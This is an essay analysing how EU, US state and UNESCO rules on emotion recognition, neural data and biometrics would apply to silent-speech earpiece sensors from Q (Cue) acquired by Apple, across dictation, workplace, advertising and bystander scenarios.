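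The word "intentions" could cover one of Q (Cue)'s patents, "Initiating an action based on a detected intention to speak". On a literal reading, a processor that uses early muscle movements to detect that the wearer is about to speak is inferring an intention from biometric data. Under the draft guidelines, "emotions or intentions" should also be interpreted broadly.

There are good arguments the other way. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act's own examples are all emotions, such as happiness and shame, and that the Commission hasn't defined an intention. The closest official example of one is a system that infers that a student is furious and about to become violent. The European Union's *Recital 44* raises concerns about emotion recognition because its scientific basis is weak and expressions vary between cultures. Neither problem applies well to a speech trigger, which anyone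 can check a second later by seeing whether the person spoke.

The Act also excludes "readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements" from emotion recognition unless they are used to infer emotions. Readily apparent movements include opening the mouth but not micromovements that the eye may miss. A regulator would probably not treat a simple wake-up trigger as emotion recognition, though the wording leaves some risk. Apple could reduce that risk by using a button or a deliberate, visible gesture.

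### What the Act requires, and from when

The EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban may be narrower than the Act's definition of emotion recognition, because the definition includes intentions and the ban mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban as covering both.

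Outside work and education, emotion recognition is classed as high-risk. Companies that make such systems will have to manage the risks, document how the systems work, and show that the systems are accurate and that people can oversee them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028.

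The amendment could also benefit early products. A high-risk system already on the market in December 2027 must meet the duties only if its design later changes significantly or public authorities use it. An earpiece sold with emotion recognition in mid-2027 might therefore avoid the duties for a time. If Apple sold a dictation earpiece first and added emotion recognition through a software update in 2028, the update would probably count as a significant change.

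The guidelines on high-risk systems are not final either. The Commission issued the draft on 19 May 2026. It isn't binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects regulators to use the guidelines as a benchmark. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) expected the final version by the end of the year.

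Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally has had to tell the people exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026). Under the full guidelines (European Commission, 2026), the notice doesn't have to explain why the system is running, though privacy law may require that. Giving notice also doesn't make an otherwise illegal use lawful.

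This duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organization that uses the system, but the Act's definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. Someone who turns on mood tracking in their own earpiece is therefore not a deployer. Apple might not be one either if it only made the device and all the processing happened locally. The GDPR could still require Apple to explain the feature if Apple decided how and why the data was used.

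A separate rule applies to Q (Cue)'s proposal to speak in a synthetic copy of the wearer's voice. AI companies must mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, and the Commission's guidelines list realistic speech in a specific person's voice as an example. The guidelines exempt assistive technology that helps people with disabilities to communicate. So someone who had lost their voice could make an unmarked call, but if a commuter used the same device to call silently from a train, the audio might need to be marked. If marking isn't technically feasible for live audio that nobody records, the guidelines allow an announcement instead.

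### Is the signal neural data?

California's SB 1223 added neural data to the CCPA's list of sensitive information. Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024) reports that the governor signed it on 28 September 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Bill expanding definition of sensitive personal information to include neural data* gives 1 January 2025 as the date it took effect. The law defines neural data as information produced by "measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system". The peripheral system includes the nerves that carry commands to the facial muscles, but the definition excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information".

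Q.ai's own descriptions support calling its signal neural data. One of its texts uses the phrase "sensing neural activity", and the long specification describes the invention's field as "discerning information from neuromuscular activity". The cheek moves because nerves make muscles contract, and words that a wearer prepares but never says are close to the private mental information that the law is meant to protect.

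A device that uses light to measure nerve activity indirectly could still count as a source of neural information. The California committee notes in its analysis that instruments rarely measure brain activity directly. It counts brain scanners that track blood flow as such sources, along with near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light into the head to measure oxygen in the blood.

The best argument on the other side comes from the same analysis, which lists "motor activity" as nonneural information, along with breathing rate and the widening of the pupils, because they are downstream physical effects. Skin movement results from motor activity, so a company that works backwards from it to the nerve signal is inferring the signal from nonneural information, which the definition excludes.

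The committee considered this exclusion necessary because all human behaviour begins in the nervous system. Without it, a video of someone waving or a record of their typing could count as neural data. Perseus Strategies (2024) similarly wrote in a press release about the law that only neurotechnologies can gather neural data. Q (Cue)'s choice of words doesn't settle the question, since its patent lawyers weren't applying California's definition.

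The drafting history leaves some doubt. According to Alston & Bird, a March 2024 version covered only information that neurotechnology could process or help to process, and it defined neurotechnology as a device that allows a connection with the nervous system. A laser that touches only the skin would fit that description poorly. Legislators later dropped the neurotechnology requirement, which the firm thinks made the definition more flexible but less clear.

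Q.ai's signal probably does not count as neural data under California law. This is awkward for Apple because Sonera, which it also bought recently, has called the output of its own magnetic sensors neural data. If both companies' sensors read the same silently mouthed word, the law might give extra protection only to Sonera's recording, even though the wearer would have the same reason to keep the word private.

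Whether the signal counts as neural data matters most for emotion. In California, a company's guess about someone's attitudes or psychological tendencies is personal information, but not sensitive in itself. If the signal were neural data, the wearer could tell the company to use it only for what an average customer would reasonably expect from the service. For dictation, that would probably exclude building an emotional profile. But this right doesn't require the company to ask before using the data.

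Colorado enacted its law in April 2024, a few months before California, and Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2024) discusses how the two laws align. Colorado's definition of neural data also covers both the central and peripheral nervous systems, but it lacks California's exclusion for inferences from nonneural information. This makes it easier to argue under Colorado's law that a cheek sensor collects neural data.

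However, Colorado protects neural data as a kind of "biological data", which only includes data that a company uses or intends to use for identification. The law might therefore apply when a company uses Q.ai's signal to unlock a phone but not when it uses the signal to estimate whether someone is sad. Where the law applies, a company needs consent before it processes the data, which is a stronger protection than California's right to restrict use.

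UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, largely avoided this dispute. Its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology on 5 November 2025, according to UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025). UNESCO says the recommendation covers both neural data and other data that can be used to infer mental states. That would include a cheek signal used to estimate anxiety. This fits consent for each inference much better, because it protects the conclusion about a person whichever sensor it came from. But the recommendation isn't binding, so a wearer couldn't sue a company for ignoring it.

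### A wearer who dictates

Ordinary dictation raises the fewest legal problems. A wearer who dictates for purely personal use has no duties under the GDPR, but Apple would have to justify processing any data it received. In California, a silently mouthed text to a friend is sensitive information if Apple handles it, but a silent question to Siri wouldn't be sensitive on that ground because Apple is the intended recipient.

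The device could count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if it uses the wearer's mood to interpret their words, as Q (Cue)'s specification proposes. The European Commission's draft guidelines classify a smartwatch as high-risk if it monitors its user's emotions and suggests ways to improve them, even if only the user sees the results. Local processing would therefore not keep the device outside the AI Act, though it could keep Apple outside Illinois's law.

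Words that the wearer chose not to send need particular care. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and dictation works without them. The device could discard any unconfirmed words within seconds.

The wearer's consent also doesn't cover the person at the other end of a call. Q (Cue)'s proposed system transcribes that person's speech to help interpret the wearer's silent words. California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to agree before anyone records it. A company would need to find out whether a brief, automatic transcript counts as a recording, or avoid the question by telling both people about the transcript.

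### An employer who issues earpieces

A warehouse might give its staff earpieces for sending silent commands to its computers in a noisy building. In the EU, it could probably do this if it explained what data it collected and why it needed that data. It shouldn't rely on the workers' consent, because someone who fears losing their job can't easily refuse.

If the warehouse used the same earpieces to score how happy or frustrated its workers were, it would break the AI Act, even if the workers had consented in writing. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission interprets "workplace" to include virtual workplaces and recruitment. The Dutch regulator also includes working from home.

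The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The medical exception doesn't cover monitoring employees for stress or burnout, and the safety exception applies to protecting life and health but not property. The Act does allow an employer to detect that a forklift driver is falling asleep, because it treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

An employer might try to call the score "engagement" instead. That would probably fail if the score reflected boredom, which the draft guidelines mention among the emotions a smartwatch might monitor. The guidelines also warn companies not to avoid the rules by calling emotions "attitudes". A score based only on drowsiness would have a better chance, although a cheek sensor might be unable to tell drowsiness from boredom.

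It is less clear whether the ban covers an earpiece bought for dictation that can also infer emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it uncertain whether the ban applies in a similar case, a meeting transcriber with emotion recognition as a secondary function. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* says that employers need safeguards to prevent such systems from detecting workers' emotional states. The safest choice would be an earpiece that doesn't let the employer turn on emotion recognition.

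Employers may have more freedom to infer intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum imagines a system that detects from an employee's face that they plan to resign. No experiment suggests that a cheek sensor could do this, but the ban might not cover a company that tried.

If Illinois's law covers the signal, an employer needs a written release but may make signing one a condition of the job. A worker would then know about the data collection but have little power to refuse it. In its recommendation, UNESCO warns against monitoring employees' mental activity without explicit consent, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. That position falls between Illinois's law and the EU's stronger ban, which applies even if workers consent.

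### An advertiser who buys engagement scores

Suppose a podcast app estimates how interested each listener was in an advertisement and sells the scores to the advertiser. In the EU, this would probably count as emotion recognition. The app's owner would already have to tell listeners about it, and would have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027, depending on when the system reached the market. The draft guidelines treat a similar system, which measures players' excitement and frustration to improve a game, as high-risk.

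The advertiser's duties depend on what data it receives. If it buys only the average score of 10,000 listeners, it probably holds no personal data. The app would still have duties, because it must score each listener to calculate the average. If the advertiser buys a score attached to each listener's account, it needs its own legal basis under the GDPR, and listeners have an absolute right to object to the use of their scores for direct marketing.

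Californians could opt out of the sale of their scores, since these are inferences about their attitudes or preferences, but they would first have to discover the sale. Their additional right to limit the use of sensitive information would apply only if the signal were neural data or revealed something else on the sensitive list, such as an illness. Illinois forbids companies to profit from biometric identifiers, but a score that couldn't identify anyone would probably fall outside its law.

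Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that UNESCO wants governments to ban the use of neural data for manipulative recommendations and to set specific rules for its use in marketing. These limits would fit the podcast app well if governments applied them to inferences from the face. Until then, Apple's App Store rule against advertising with facial data might protect an American listener more than the law does, if Apple extended the rule to the cheek sensor and enforced it.

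### A sensor aimed at a stranger

Q (Cue)'s specification also allows for a sensor that isn't worn on the body. A shop could, in principle, aim one at customers waiting at a counter. Reading their words would be difficult because people turn their heads and walk away, but detecting a smile or a pulse would be easier.

If the shop used the sensor to estimate customers' moods, it would have to tell them so by the time the sensor first recorded them. In the Commission's example of a system that sorts visitors by age, the organizer puts a visible notice at every entrance. A notice doesn't give the shop a legal ground to collect the data, so the GDPR could still prohibit the collection. If the shop compared customers' movements with a database to find out who they were, it would probably be using remote biometric identification, which the AI Act also treats as high-risk.

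The AI Act has no similar category for reading a stranger's words. A sensor that only transcribed what people mouthed would not infer their identity or emotions, so most of the protection would have to come from the GDPR. The shop would need a strong reason to record private speech, and it seems unlikely to have one.

Both EU laws have exceptions for personal activities, but these would probably not cover a curious individual who aimed a speckle sensor at people on a park bench. Conventus Law considers the AI Act's exception narrower than it seems, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that filming a public street with a home security camera was not a purely personal activity.

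American law is less certain. The CCPA applies to businesses, not private individuals, and Illinois's biometric privacy law might not cover a sensor that transcribes words without identifying the speaker. The federal wiretapping law protects "any oral communication uttered by a person" who reasonably expects privacy. A court would have to decide whether a person who makes no sound has uttered anything. If not, that law would protect silent speech less than a whisper, even though silent speech is meant to be more private.

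Asking for permission can't solve this problem, because the stranger may never know the sensor is there. A manufacturer could prevent some misuse by designing the laser to work only while the device is on its owner's ear, but someone could still build a sensor without that restriction.
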